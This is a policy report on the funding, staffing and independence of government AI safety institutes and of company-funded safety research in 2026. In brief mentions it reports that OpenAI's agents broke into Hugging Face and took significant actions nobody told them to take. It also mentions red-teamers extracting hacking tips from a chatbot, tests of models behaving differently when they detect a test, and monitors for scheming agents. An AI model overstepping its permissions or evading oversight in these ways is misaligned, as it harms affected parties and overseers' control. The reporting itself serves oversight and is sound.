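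AI companies pay far more still. Many of the institute's staff turned down packages worth millions of dollars, according to The New York Times, for what some of them called a government "tour of duty". One of them, Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who leads the team that tries to break models' safeguards, joined after Harvard instead of taking a job in San Francisco. The institute can offer such people access to unreleased models and colleagues who know about real weapons and cyber attacks. But people on a tour of duty expect to leave, possibly for a company whose models they have tested.

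The institute has priority access to public computing programmes, so it has more resources than its budget suggests. It can run large experiments on open models without asking a company for computing. Other researchers use the same programmes, so adding the programmes' full value to the institute's budget would overstate its resources.

With this money, the institute had by May 2026 found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested. Davies's team got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in only about six hours. When Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company did not release it to the public, the institute published its findings within six days.

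### CAISI's budget and staff

CAISI received $10m in fiscal 2026, the same as in the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's figure of $15m includes half of a $10m loan spread over two years from a federal fund for modernising technology. The loan is useful but a poor basis for permanent jobs.

Transformer reported that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. If UK AISI has about 100 employees, CAISI has around 30 at most. Some of them are very good, including Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI. But Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that the government struggled to hire people who could test AI models, because they could easily earn more elsewhere. CAISI also uses guest researchers and works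 with non-profits, which helps it do more than its own staff could do alone.

The difference in resources seems to show in the results. OpenAI described its tests of GPT-5.6 in technical documents published at release, and Anthropic did the same for Mythos and a related model, Fable. In these documents, Transformer found several vulnerabilities credited to UK AISI and none credited to CAISI. CAISI may have found some that the companies didn't mention, so this evidence is not conclusive.

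No law specifically establishes CAISI. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wants to establish it in law, partly so that each new administration doesn't start again with a new agency. The House science committee approved his bill unanimously in June 2026. The bill would authorise $20m a year, twice the current appropriation, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

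Obernolte thinks CAISI needs closer to $100m a year, slightly more than UK AISI's budget before its October increase. FedScoop reported that he proposed this amount and then withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. Transformer's sources blamed a House rule that stops such bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriations committee, in this case $20m. Either way, cost was hardly the obstacle. In its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee recommended about $81bn for all the agencies in the bill, roughly 8,000 times CAISI's $10m.

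### Institutes in other countries

Several other governments have founded similar institutes. The Canadian government promised C$50m over five years when it launched its institute in 2024, and the Australian government announced A$29.9m for its own in 2025. A dash in the table marks a missing figure, though the government may have published one.

| | Budget | Staff | Host body |
|---|---|---|---|
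| United Kingdom | About £60m to £67m a year, before the October 2026 increase (estimate) | About 100 (May 2026) | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| United States | $10m, plus about $5m from a loan (2026) | About 30 (estimate) | National Institute of Standards and Technology |
| Canada | C$50m over five years (announced 2024) | — | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada |
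| Australia | A$29.9m (announced 2025) | — | Department of Industry, Science and Resources |
| Japan | — | — | Information-technology Promotion Agency |
| Singapore | — | — | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University |
| South Korea | — | — | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute |
| India | — | — | IndiaAI Mission, Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology |

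Canada's C$10m a year is similar in scale to CAISI's budget, so Britain's larger budget looks like the exception. An institute with so little money can write guidance and join tests that others lead, but it can hardly examine every important model before release. Singapore chose a university centre to host its institute and South Korea chose a research institute, which may put ministers further from the daily work than in Britain, even if the government still provides the money.

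### What the renamings changed

The British and American institutes both had "safety" in their names until 2025. If renaming an institute redirected its research, its work after the change should differ from its work before.

Peter Kyle, then UK technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute at a conference in Munich in February 2025. He said in the government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that the institute's work "won't change". But the release also said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and that it would gain a team, working with the Home Office, to study criminal uses of AI such as fraud and the production of child sexual abuse images.

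Kyle was mostly right. Before the renaming, the institute tested whether models could help with biological, chemical and cyber attacks or escape their creators' control. In May 2026 it was still working on those attacks and was also studying how AI might manipulate people and whether models behave differently when they detect a test. In 2025 it published a study of how chatbots can change people's political opinions, which implies a fairly broad idea of security. The government narrowed the remit slightly but kept its main subjects. This was still a political decision about research, and anyone who had hoped to study bias at the institute had to do it elsewhere.

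On paper, the American government went much further. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. SSTI, an American organisation that follows innovation policy, reported that the centre was to be industry's main point of contact in government for testing and joint research. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the centre, which did not include loss of control: spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, deploying American AI securely and protecting it from adversaries.

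The centre's actual work changed less. Two people told Transformer that it went on testing frontier models. In May 2026 it agreed to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, which ABC Color's *EE.UU. acuerda con Google, Microsoft y xAI revisar sus modelos de IA* (2026) attributed partly to alarm over Mythos. It also did loss-of-control work, regardless of the focus areas set out in March. In October, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, it and two security agencies published advice on agents that take significant actions nobody told them to take. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reported that the advice covered how to contain such agents and when to restart them.

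The centre's publications reflect the new priorities. Before the renaming, the centre and its British counterpart published joint tests of unreleased models. Since then, most of the models named in NIST's list of the centre's work have been Chinese, from DeepSeek and Z.ai. A report on a Chinese model's weaknesses helps buyers and security officials, and it also suits a government that wants the world to use American AI.

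Names alone are a poor guide to what these bodies do. NIST also runs a consortium of about 280 companies, universities and other organisations, which dropped "safety" from its name in May 2026. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that its new working groups would cover risks and impacts, bias, and chemical and biological security, among other subjects. CAISI changed its name again that autumn, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump ordered the executive branch to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026), the new term covers the same technologies as the old one, at least in the Marine Corps' guidance.

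The more serious interference came between the two American renamings. In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had worked at Anthropic, and Transformer reported that he was removed partly because of the administration's hostility to the company. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since run the centre as acting director. In May the Commerce Department removed details of the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website without explanation. Transformer also reported that in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models.

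NIST's list includes an August item on a Z.ai model and the October advice on agents, so the Associated Press went too far when it said in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The administration may have exempted Chinese models from the ban or relaxed it later. If it exempted them, American companies can still expect the centre to keep quiet about their faults, which damages its credibility more than a general ban would.

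Congress kept the centre's appropriation at $10m a year throughout these events, so a director who watched only the budget would have concluded that little had changed.

### Does public money make an institute independent?

Public money removes one important pressure, because Davies and his colleagues can break OpenAI's safeguards in an afternoon and report it without risking their own salaries. Sunak made this argument when he told The New York Times that companies can't be left to "mark their own homework".

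A company can still try to influence ministers, who have their own reasons to listen. For example, when Kyle announced the institute's new name in Munich, the government's press release also announced a partnership with Anthropic to improve public services and help the economy grow. Another part of the department had negotiated the partnership, and nothing suggests that the institute went easier on Anthropic's models afterwards. But the same minister was responsible for attracting the company and for testing its products. The Commerce Department is in a similar position, since its main job is to promote economic growth. Some members of Congress have discussed moving CAISI to another department for that reason, and Obernolte's bill would require a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST.

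Political control also has advantages. Somebody has to decide which risks matter most to the public, and Leung argued in TIME that only governments can do so legitimately. Researchers who work close to ministers are also more likely to be heard. Transformer counts UK AISI's links with the prime minister's office and the security services among its strengths, and contrasts them with CAISI's position during the dispute over Mythos and Fable. CAISI apparently tested the technology days before the government imposed export controls on those models, but its results seem to have had little effect on the decision. The president's advisers and several business leaders had more influence.

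The White House has since brought the centre closer. In October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move there and answer to Kratsios and the National Cyber Director. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics feared that the centre would soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry, while others thought it might gain influence and money, and both could happen. UK AISI's closeness to ministers is less worrying, mainly because the institute still publishes results that embarrass companies. But it keeps much of its research private, so outsiders can't be sure what it leaves out.

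Companies also control access to their models. UK AISI has no regulatory powers, and companies don't tell its researchers how they train their best systems. An institute with £60m a year can't test a model that its developer declines to share. More money would pay for more thorough testing, but it wouldn't give institutes a right of access. In the US, neither the government nor the companies are legally required to act on CAISI's findings.

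Most of the leading models are American, which is a further problem for Britain. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing. In October 2026 it began testing the newest models after working with the developers and the US government, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). If the US government can restrict exports of a model, as it did with Mythos and Fable, Britain may need its goodwill as well as the company's.

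The industry has also campaigned for the institutes to have more money. OpenAI asked American policymakers to give CAISI more funding and support. According to *Budget Bytes* (2026), techUK, which represents British technology companies, requested more for UK AISI before the October Budget and welcomed the £120m as a win. Companies have legitimate reasons to support the institutes, which find faults that companies would want to fix anyway. A company may well also prefer voluntary tests by competent officials to compulsory ones by a regulator. But if legislators fund an institute partly because the companies recommend it, the companies regain a little of the influence over its budget that public money was meant to remove.

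A law establishing CAISI would help, mainly by making the centre harder to abolish and easier to recruit for. It wouldn't necessarily have prevented the events of 2026, when the White House removed a director and, by Transformer's account, stopped the publication of reports, but didn't try to abolish the centre. The White House could do the same to a centre with a statute and $100m a year, unless the statute also specified who may dismiss the director and when the results must be published.

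## Company cash through shared funds, memberships and research agreements

UK AISI pays its own staff with public money, but it also runs a research fund to which OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic contribute. Companies also fund safety research by paying yearly fees to university centres and associations, and by signing joint research agreements with government laboratories. What a company gets in return depends mostly on who chooses the topics, who picks the researchers and who owns the results.

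| | Pooled fund | Membership | Joint research agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company gives | Money or credits, alongside other donors | A yearly fee to a centre or association | Mostly staff time, data, equipment or software |
| Who chooses the topic | The fund's managers set priorities and researchers propose projects | The centre's researchers, often after talking to members | The partners together |
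| Who picks the researchers | A review panel | The centre | Each partner assigns its own |
| Who owns the results | Usually the researchers | Usually the centre, which may release them to everyone | Usually each partner owns what its own staff invent |

### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project, led by UK AISI, funds alignment and control research. It opened on 30 July 2025 with over £15m, and the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* listed nine other backers, including Anthropic, Schmidt Sciences, the Canadian AI Safety Institute and Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS. In February 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft, the Australian government's institute and three private funders joined. They brought £12m of new money, which raised the total to £27m, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI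 alignment research*.

OpenAI gave $7.5m (about £5.6m), which is 21% of the £27m fund and 47% of the money added in February. The fund's 60 projects would get £450,000 each on average, so OpenAI's contribution would cover about 12 of them. If the £27m includes the free cloud computing that AWS offered at launch, worth up to £5m, OpenAI's share of the cash is closer to a quarter.

Neither of the government's press releases gives the amount that Anthropic or Microsoft contributed, so outsiders can't tell whether the three AI developers together supplied a quarter of the fund or half of it.

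The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) chose the subject, which its *Our priority research areas* page describes as how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they try to, and how to design systems that don't try. Researchers could propose theoretical, experimental or non-technical work on this subject.

The competition had two stages. Applicants first sent a short outline, with at most 500 words on the problem they wanted to solve. More than 800 outlines arrived, from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI's researchers reviewed them, and 101 applicants reached the next stage. Each spent three or four weeks improving the proposal with a "research sponsor" at UK AISI, who could suggest changes to its method, scope and budget. A panel that included none of the sponsors assessed the full applications, and a selection board made the final decisions. It funded 60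 projects, about one in 13 of the original applications and six in ten of those on the shortlist. UK AISI's staff therefore had the most influence at the outline stage, when seven out of eight applications dropped out.

Donors could also influence which projects were chosen. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allows each funder to review and score applications by its own criteria before the final decision. It makes no exception for companies, so Anthropic, which backed the fund from the start, could have given low scores to research it disliked. One donor's low score could matter a lot if no other donor wanted to pay for the project, though it isn't a veto.

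OpenAI had less opportunity to influence the selection. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that its grant did not influence the selection process and only allowed the fund to support more projects that experts had already vetted. This is believable because UK AISI had published its priorities seven months before OpenAI's announcement, and full applications had been due in October. In a later round, though, OpenAI would be a donor from the beginning and, unless UK AISI changed the rules, would have the same right to score applications as everyone else.

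The Alignment Project is also only partly pooled. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation contributing up to $1m (presumably Canadian dollars) on behalf of the Canadian institute, said this money was specifically for Canadian research. Only some backers accept applications from companies, and private investors in the coalition buy shares in start-ups rather than giving them grants. Researchers may well know whose money they are spending, whereas in a fully pooled fund they couldn't tell, and any donor would find it hard to expect gratitude.

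The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) states that recipients keep any intellectual property in their results, but the Alignment Project gets a free, worldwide licence to use it and can pass that licence on to others. These could presumably include the AI companies in the coalition. This is reasonable for safety methods, which do little good unless developers adopt them. But a start-up that hopes to sell its method to OpenAI or Anthropic may be giving them the right to use it for free.

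The terms on publication are weaker. When applicants asked whether they would need approval to publish, the UK AI Security Institute replied that any restrictions would depend on the funding source and the type of project, and advised them to check before releasing results. Some caution makes sense for work that could help attackers, but a fund with company donors could have promised that no donor could block a paper.

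Companies have probably had little to block so far. UK AISI described three of the 60 projects in detail. Economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere are studying how rules and incentives could govern AI systems, including what happens when designers deliberately make a system forget things. Researchers at Stanford are testing a training method that makes the outcome easier to predict. LawZero, a non-profit, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, in ordinary language. None of the three aims to find fault with a particular company's product. The Alignment Project is therefore good evidence that companies will pay for general research that a government body selects, but much weaker evidence that they would pay, on the same terms, for tests of the models they sell.

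According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, an expert advisory board "led" the Project. Its seven members include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser, Redwood Research's chief executive, a Google DeepMind scientist, and Zico Kolter, who also sits on OpenAI's board. Under the application guidance, however, the assessment panel and the selection board choose the projects, so the advisers probably influenced the general direction more than individual awards. This matters because Bengio founded LawZero, one of the winners. UK AISI said it would consider conflicts of interest from the first review onwards.

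The money goes to the researcher's employer rather than the researcher. Renaissance Philanthropy, one of the private funders that joined in February, helps administer OpenAI's grant. The university, non-profit or company signs a funding agreement, does the work, reports on its milestones and is paid monthly in arrears. The grant covers all eligible costs, including a share of rent and administration, but not lobbying, staff training or equipment meant to last well beyond the project.

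Payment in arrears hardly matters to a large university, but it ties up part of a small laboratory's reserve. An average award spent evenly over a year would come to £37,500 a month. If each month's payment arrived a month after the report, the laboratory would always have roughly £75,000 of its own money in the project. A young non-profit in Apart Research's position in 2025 might not have that much to spare. UK AISI may pay one instalment in advance, but only in exceptional circumstances.

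When the government announced the first awards in February, it said a second round would open in the summer of 2026. By August, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* page, applications were closed and a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although the institute expected to offer other academic grants. The page also states that the first round awarded over £27m, which was the whole fund. Another round would have needed new donations or more public money, and the February announcement mentioned neither. The Chancellor's extra £120m for UK AISI could pay for one if the institute chooses, but a researcher who turned down other work in the spring to prepare an application would still have lost a year.

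### The AI Safety Fund

AI companies already had a smaller pooled fund. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI started the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with philanthropic donors including Schmidt Sciences, Jaan Tallinn and two American foundations, Packard and Patrick J. McGovern. The four companies had also founded an industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, whose *AI Safety Fund* page puts the total from all donors at just over $10m. OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project was three-quarters of that amount.

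The donors at first had an outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, run the fund. It began the first round of grants in April 2024. Late that year, the fund invited proposals for a second round, on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents, and synthetic content, and received more than 100. In December 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 winners, who shared more than $5m. The average grant was at least $450,000, somewhat less than the Alignment Project's £450,000.

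Meridian closed between the call and the announcement, after saying in June 2025 that it would wind down, and the Forum began to manage the fund itself. The companies' own association now handles money meant for independent research, some of it on the companies' products.

This is a bigger problem than it would be at the Alignment Project, because many of the grants fund work that could embarrass a donor. SecureBio is testing whether AI agents can carry out tasks that would help someone cause large-scale harm. The University of Illinois is assessing the cybersecurity risks of agents that operate a computer. Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in deceptive behaviour, is building monitors to catch agents that scheme against their users. A company might want these results but prefer that they be published after its next release.

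The list of winners shows no sign of favouritism. It includes several established evaluators, and the projects don't look easy. But the fund wrote the calls for proposals while Meridian was still in charge, so the second round is weak evidence of how the Frontier Model Forum will behave on its own. The Forum calls the review process rigorous but doesn't name the reviewers. It plans to spend the remaining money on narrowly defined projects that address "urgent bottlenecks", and will presumably decide what counts as one.

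The fund may have been kept in-house for an innocent reason. Less than half of the original money, perhaps much less, was left after the second round, and a new administrator would have charged for its work. The donors could have avoided the problem by naming a successor at the start, or by agreeing that the money would go to an existing grantmaker if Meridian closed. Omitting such a provision would be hard to excuse in a larger fund.

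### Memberships at Stanford and the Partnership on AI

A pooled fund usually receives money once and then spends it, while a membership brings in a smaller sum every year the company renews. The Stanford Center for AI Safety's *Industry Affiliates Program* publishes its prices, so it is unusually easy to see what companies are buying.

| Level | Yearly fee | What the member gets |
|---|---|---|
| Supporter | $50,000 | Invitations to the annual summit and other events, a logo on display, a discount on some executive courses |
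| Associate | $150,000 | The above, plus help with recruiting students, a yearly meeting with faculty, involvement in one research theme, and the right to propose speakers |
| Strategic | $300,000 | The above, plus a second meeting with faculty each year, involvement in a second research theme, contact with several research groups, and support for research or a scholar in the company's name |

Members at the two higher levels can also send a visiting scholar for another $75,000. An Associate that did so would pay $225,000 a year.

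The centre releases all its research and software as open source. When a member pays for research, the centre shares the results with the other members and the public, so a company that wants only the findings can wait and read them for free. Members pay mostly for contact with people, such as students they might hire and professors whose opinions they want early. Sending an employee as a visiting scholar gives a company the closest contact, because someone who works at the centre for months will hear about experiments long before anyone publishes them.

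Making results public prevents a member from funding a study and then suppressing it, but it doesn't help with studies that nobody starts. Stanford invites companies to help define research projects as well as sponsor them, and a professor who meets the same sponsor twice a year will learn which questions interest the company. That is often useful, because companies know things about deployed systems that academics don't. But a sponsor is unlikely to propose a study of its own worst product, and a professor with other projects to work on may not propose one either.

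The fees are modest compared with the cost of safety research. A Strategic membership would not pay for even one researcher at the twelve-person laboratory in Berkeley, although it would go further on graduate students. A centre would need many members to cover its costs from fees. One with two Strategic members, four Associates and six Supporters would receive $1.5m a year. Losing a Supporter would cut its income by 3% and losing a Strategic member by 20%, so the director would worry most about the two Strategic members, which also have the most access to the faculty.

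The Partnership on AI is a non-profit association of companies, universities and campaign groups that started with multi-year grants from Apple, Amazon, Meta, Google and DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft. It mostly brings its members together to agree on good practice, so it isn't a research laboratory in the sense that METR is. Each member company makes a yearly contribution. The Partnership's *Transparency and Governance* page states that its primary corporate funding is always for general operations. The company can't earmark this money for a project, and it is legally a charitable contribution with no goods or services in return. A larger contribution is supposed to buy no extra influence over any project, whereas a company that pays Stanford more gets involved in a second research theme.

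Companies influence the Partnership through its board instead. The bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and from non-profit organisations. Six of each sat on the first board, with Google and DeepMind sharing a seat. Directors approve the overall research plan but don't decide what an individual project concludes. If the company directors and non-profit directors voted against each other, neither side would have a majority. The companies together could therefore stop the Partnership from taking on a subject, which no single company could do, but they couldn't force it to take one on.

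For an evaluator, the Partnership's rule on money is better than Stanford's. Unearmarked money gives staff freedom within the year, although a company can still decline to renew. The word "primary" leaves room for some corporate money on other terms, so a laboratory copying the rule would do well to omit it. The Partnership's rule on governance is worse than Stanford's, because half the board seats would be far too many for companies to hold at an organisation that tests their products.

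### CRADAs and the American consortium

American government laboratories often work with companies under a cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA. Congress created these agreements in the 1980s, mainly to bring inventions from federal laboratories to market. Both sides can contribute staff, equipment, buildings and knowledge, but only the partner can give the other side money.

Before work begins, the two sides agree who will own any inventions. Normally each owns what its own employees invent. The government keeps a free licence to use the company's inventions for government purposes, and the company can choose to take an exclusive licence, in an agreed field, on inventions by government employees. The laboratory must protect trade secrets the company brings, and can withhold commercially valuable results of the joint work from the public for up to five years.

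Those terms suit a new sensor or vaccine, which a company may not develop without some protection from competitors, but they are less suited to safety research. A method for testing whether a model will help someone build a weapon is most useful when every developer and evaluator can use it, and five years is longer than most AI models stay in service. The partners can agree to publish sooner, but the laboratory has to request it.

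NIST used CRADAs for the large consortium it set up with the US AI Safety Institute in early 2024. Over 600 organisations sent letters of interest, and about 200 joined at the start. NIST published statements from members including Amazon, the chipmaker AMD, the oil company BP, the Cleveland Clinic and a company that offers mental health care to children. Members sign the agreement with NIST and provide expertise, products, data or models. One small firm, Civic Hacker, said it was contributing staff, software, prototypes and memos. METR and Apollo Research also joined. METR could do so without breaking its rule against company money, because members work alongside the companies but are not paid by them.

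NIST initially promised that the work would be "open and transparent", but FedScoop reported in May 2026 that the agency had not published any records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments, so it was hard to know what the roughly 280 members had been doing for two years. When NIST renamed the consortium that month, it asked existing members to sign an amendment. It expected activities to resume "in earnest" in August.

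The amended agreement restricts what members may say about the consortium. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, members may describe the consortium publicly only in prescribed wording, which includes a statement that NIST doesn't endorse any product. NIST threatens to take "appropriate action" against members who go further. Members may repost NIST's announcements but must send NIST drafts of outside articles, such as opinion pieces, for clearance.

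The rule is partly meant to stop companies from advertising a NIST endorsement, which is sensible. It also makes it hard for a member to say publicly that the consortium is wasting its time. The FAQ doesn't specify whether members must clear only articles about the consortium or also their independent research on the same subject. An evaluator should get the answer in writing before it signs, since a government body might otherwise claim the right to read its papers before publication.

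A consortium this size can write test methods and standard forms for documenting models, and both are among its current tasks. It is poorly suited to examining unreleased models, because no company wants its competitors present. The government does that work through separate agreements with individual developers. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, and that developers often supplied versions with some or all safeguards removed. Two or three dozen people with the right access seem to have produced more than the 280 organisations did, or at least more that outsiders can see.

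### Sematech and matched funding

None of these arrangements requires government and industry to contribute equally. The best-known American example of equal funding is Sematech, a research consortium that 14 American chipmakers, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, formed in 1987 because they were losing ground to Japanese competitors. For several years the Department of Defense paid about $100m a year and the companies together paid about the same.

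Each Sematech member paid 1% of its semiconductor sales a year, with a minimum of $1m and a maximum of $15m. A company with sales of $500m therefore paid $5m a year and shared in a programme worth about $200m. Because the formula was fixed, a member couldn't offer to pay more, or threaten to pay less, to influence what Sematech studied. Members also lent engineers, who made up more than half of the technical staff at the laboratory in Austin, Texas.

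Matching appeals to governments because every public dollar pays for two dollars of research, and because companies are unlikely to put their own money into something useless. But the companies' share isn't always additional research spending. The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow compared Sematech's members with other chipmakers and estimated in 1996 that membership led companies to cut their total research spending by roughly $300m a year, about three times what the government was contributing. They thought the cut might be a good sign, since members may have stopped duplicating each other's experiments. It also suggested that the companies would have been willing to pay for Sematech without a subsidy. Federal funding ended in 1996, and the consortium continued without it.

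Sematech's members also didn't want to reveal their best manufacturing methods to each other, so the consortium moved towards helping the suppliers that sold equipment to all of them. The NIST consortium has likewise ended up with common tools for everyone, while the sensitive work happens elsewhere.

A safety programme should perhaps copy the fixed formula, because it would take away a large donor's power to bargain. The rest of Sematech's design transfers badly. Chipmakers paid for Sematech because they expected to make better chips and more money. They were the customers for the research, and a disappointing result meant only that a technique didn't work. An AI company also benefits from some safety research, but a bad evaluation can prevent a product launch. Engineers on loan were one of Sematech's strengths, but in a safety programme they would be testing their own employer's model.

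Matching company donations with public money could make the imbalance worse. If the British government had matched company donations to the Alignment Project pound for pound, OpenAI's £5.6m would have brought in another £5.6m from taxpayers. That would be fine as long as UK AISI still set the priorities. But if the government matched whatever safety research companies chose to support, public money would also go to alignment, leaving tests of the companies' own models without funding from either source.

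## Company computing and model access given in place of cash

OpenAI's £5.6m for the Alignment Project was in cash, which researchers could spend on salaries. Eight months later the company promised almost 18 times as much, none of it in cash, to the AI Biosecurity Lab, a new British laboratory that the government announced on 24 October 2026. The lab is due to receive £100m of public money and up to £200m from OpenAI and Anthropic in model credits, computing, access and technical help. Ten days before the announcement, the chipmaker Nvidia had pledged $250m of computing to British researchers. These in-kind contributions are nominally much larger than the companies' cash gifts, but credits are usually worth less than the same amount in cash.

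### How credits work and why companies prefer them

A company gives model credits by opening an account for the recipient and putting a balance in it. Whenever the recipient's software sends text to a model, the company counts the tokens going in and out and deducts their price from the balance. The company sets that price and can change it. It also decides how many requests the account can make per minute, which questions the model will refuse, and whether unused credits expire. Cloud computing credits work much the same way, except that the company charges for hours on its machines and the recipient chooses what to run on them.

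Credits cost the donor less than cash. The list price includes profit and part of the cost of developing the model, which the company has already paid, so supplying £1m of use may cost the company far less than £1m. Unused credits cost it almost nothing. The saving shrinks when computing is scarce, because free use may then displace a paying customer.

Companies are more generous with credits than with money. Scientific American reported that OpenAI had committed $1m in total to a set of biosecurity grants, and that each winner could also receive up to $1m in credits. If there were five winners, they would share $1m in cash but could receive up to $5m in credits. One winner, NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, planned to use its credits to label information so that it could analyse more of it.

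A company that donates credits can also learn from how people use them. OpenAI expects its partnerships to produce evidence that will inform safeguards and evaluations, according to *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, its plan for using AI against biological threats. A company that supplies the model may be able to see researchers' queries daily, unless the agreement forbids this, while one that gives money might get a report once a year.

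Companies also have commercial reasons to provide access to their models. OpenAI sponsors outside developers who use its models for biodefence, and has opened its life-sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, to some government bodies. R&D World described this as an extension of the company's growing business with the US government, which already included a $200m Defense Department pilot and work at three national laboratories. OpenAI has also invested in biodefence start-ups, according to the Miami Herald, which listed $30m for Valthos and $15m for Red Queen Bio. If a public laboratory develops its methods on OpenAI's models, health agencies that adopt those methods may have to buy the same models.

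Companies also have a good safety reason to limit access, since a model that can help design a vaccine might also help design a pathogen. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) advises developers to match their access controls to the risk of each tool. OpenAI restricts GPT-Rosalind to users it has vetted, so even a well-funded laboratory needs the company's approval to use it.

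### Which support a laboratory could replace

How much a laboratory depends on a donor is mostly a question of what it would do if the support stopped.

| Support | Possible replacement | Difficulty of replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| General cloud computing | Another cloud company or a public supercomputer | Low, if the laboratory has cash or a public allocation |
| Credits for the donor's own models | A rival's model or an open one | Moderate for everyday work, impossible if the laboratory is studying the donor's model |
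| Privileged access to unreleased or restricted models | At best, a rival's restricted model | Very high |
| Staff time | Consultants or new employees | Moderate for ordinary engineering, high for inside knowledge of the model |

General computing is the easiest form of in-kind support to replace. If Amazon stopped giving the Alignment Project free cloud computing, the researchers could rent machines elsewhere, though they would need money to do so and might lose a few weeks moving their data and software.

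Model credits are less flexible. The AI Biosecurity Lab can spend its credits on the donors' models, according to WAM's *UK to invest £100 mn in 'world first' AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). A researcher who uses a model to summarise papers could switch to a competitor's in an afternoon. A team that has spent a year measuring how often one model makes a particular mistake would have to start again if it switched, and an evaluator that tests the donor's own model can't switch.

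An institute that is refused privileged access to a company's model cannot buy a replacement from another supplier. If Anthropic had refused to let UK AISI test Mythos, the institute could not have produced its findings, which security experts widely cited, according to The New York Times.

The value of a company's staff time depends on the task. Almost any good engineer can help a laboratory connect its database to a model, but far fewer people can explain why the model started refusing harmless questions after an update, and most of them work for the developer.

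### The AI Biosecurity Lab

The Lab will first work on biological defence, not alignment research. The Cabinet Office wants it to detect emerging biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines, treatments and other medical countermeasures. Its announced tasks don't include testing whether OpenAI's or Anthropic's models are dangerous, which UK AISI already does. The Lab is still a useful case for AI safety research because it combines government cash with a large amount of support from frontier AI companies.

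OpenAI will provide £100m in computing and model credits, as well as access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will provide up to £100m in model credits, model access and dedicated technical support, but it is unclear from the announcement whether the access and support count towards that maximum. Google DeepMind will collaborate on research and "look to" provide access to its models, while Basecamp Research, a British company that builds AI models for biology, will share its models and expertise. Neither of these two companies put a value on its help.

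HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) described the whole £200m more simply, as "AI model credits". The difference matters because the Lab could probably use general computing to run anyone's software, including open biological models, whereas OpenAI's model credits pay only for OpenAI's models. Neither announcement gives the split between general computing and model credits.

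OpenAI will provide its access through its Rosalind Biodefense programme. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes free use of GPT-Rosalind and launch support for vetted developers. The first participants include Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which screens synthetic DNA orders to catch dangerous ones. OpenAI also gave access to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international organisation that funds vaccine development. Qualified applicants anywhere in the world can apply, so the Lab might have joined the programme without a £100m partnership. The partnership may mainly add more usage, along with any models that OpenAI doesn't offer to other participants.

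The government hopes philanthropists will also contribute. It has said little about how the Lab will work, apart from its independent non-profit status and its scientific advisory committee. Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, pointed out that the announcement named no director, site or start date, and gave no period for the £100m of public money. It also left out who will appoint the board, whether the companies will have seats on it, when the credits expire and what price the companies used to value them. Two weeks later, a Budget summary by techUK repeated the figures, and the government does not seem to have supplied the missing details by mid-November.

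The funding period affects almost everything else. With £100m, a laboratory could spend £33m a year for three years or £10m a year for ten.

If the Lab had 100 staff and all the support lasted five years, it would have £20m a year in cash and up to £40m a year in company support. If all £40m were credits, they would come to £400,000 (about $530,000) a year for each employee, more than five times what the hypothetical laboratory in Berkeley budgets for each researcher's computing. At an assumed price of £10 per million tokens, each employee would have to use about 90 million tokens of each company's credits every working day. That is more text than anyone could read, so the Lab could use the credits only by running large numbers of AI agents for long periods. It would need cash to pay engineers to set up the agents and scientists to check the results.

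### Nvidia's pledge

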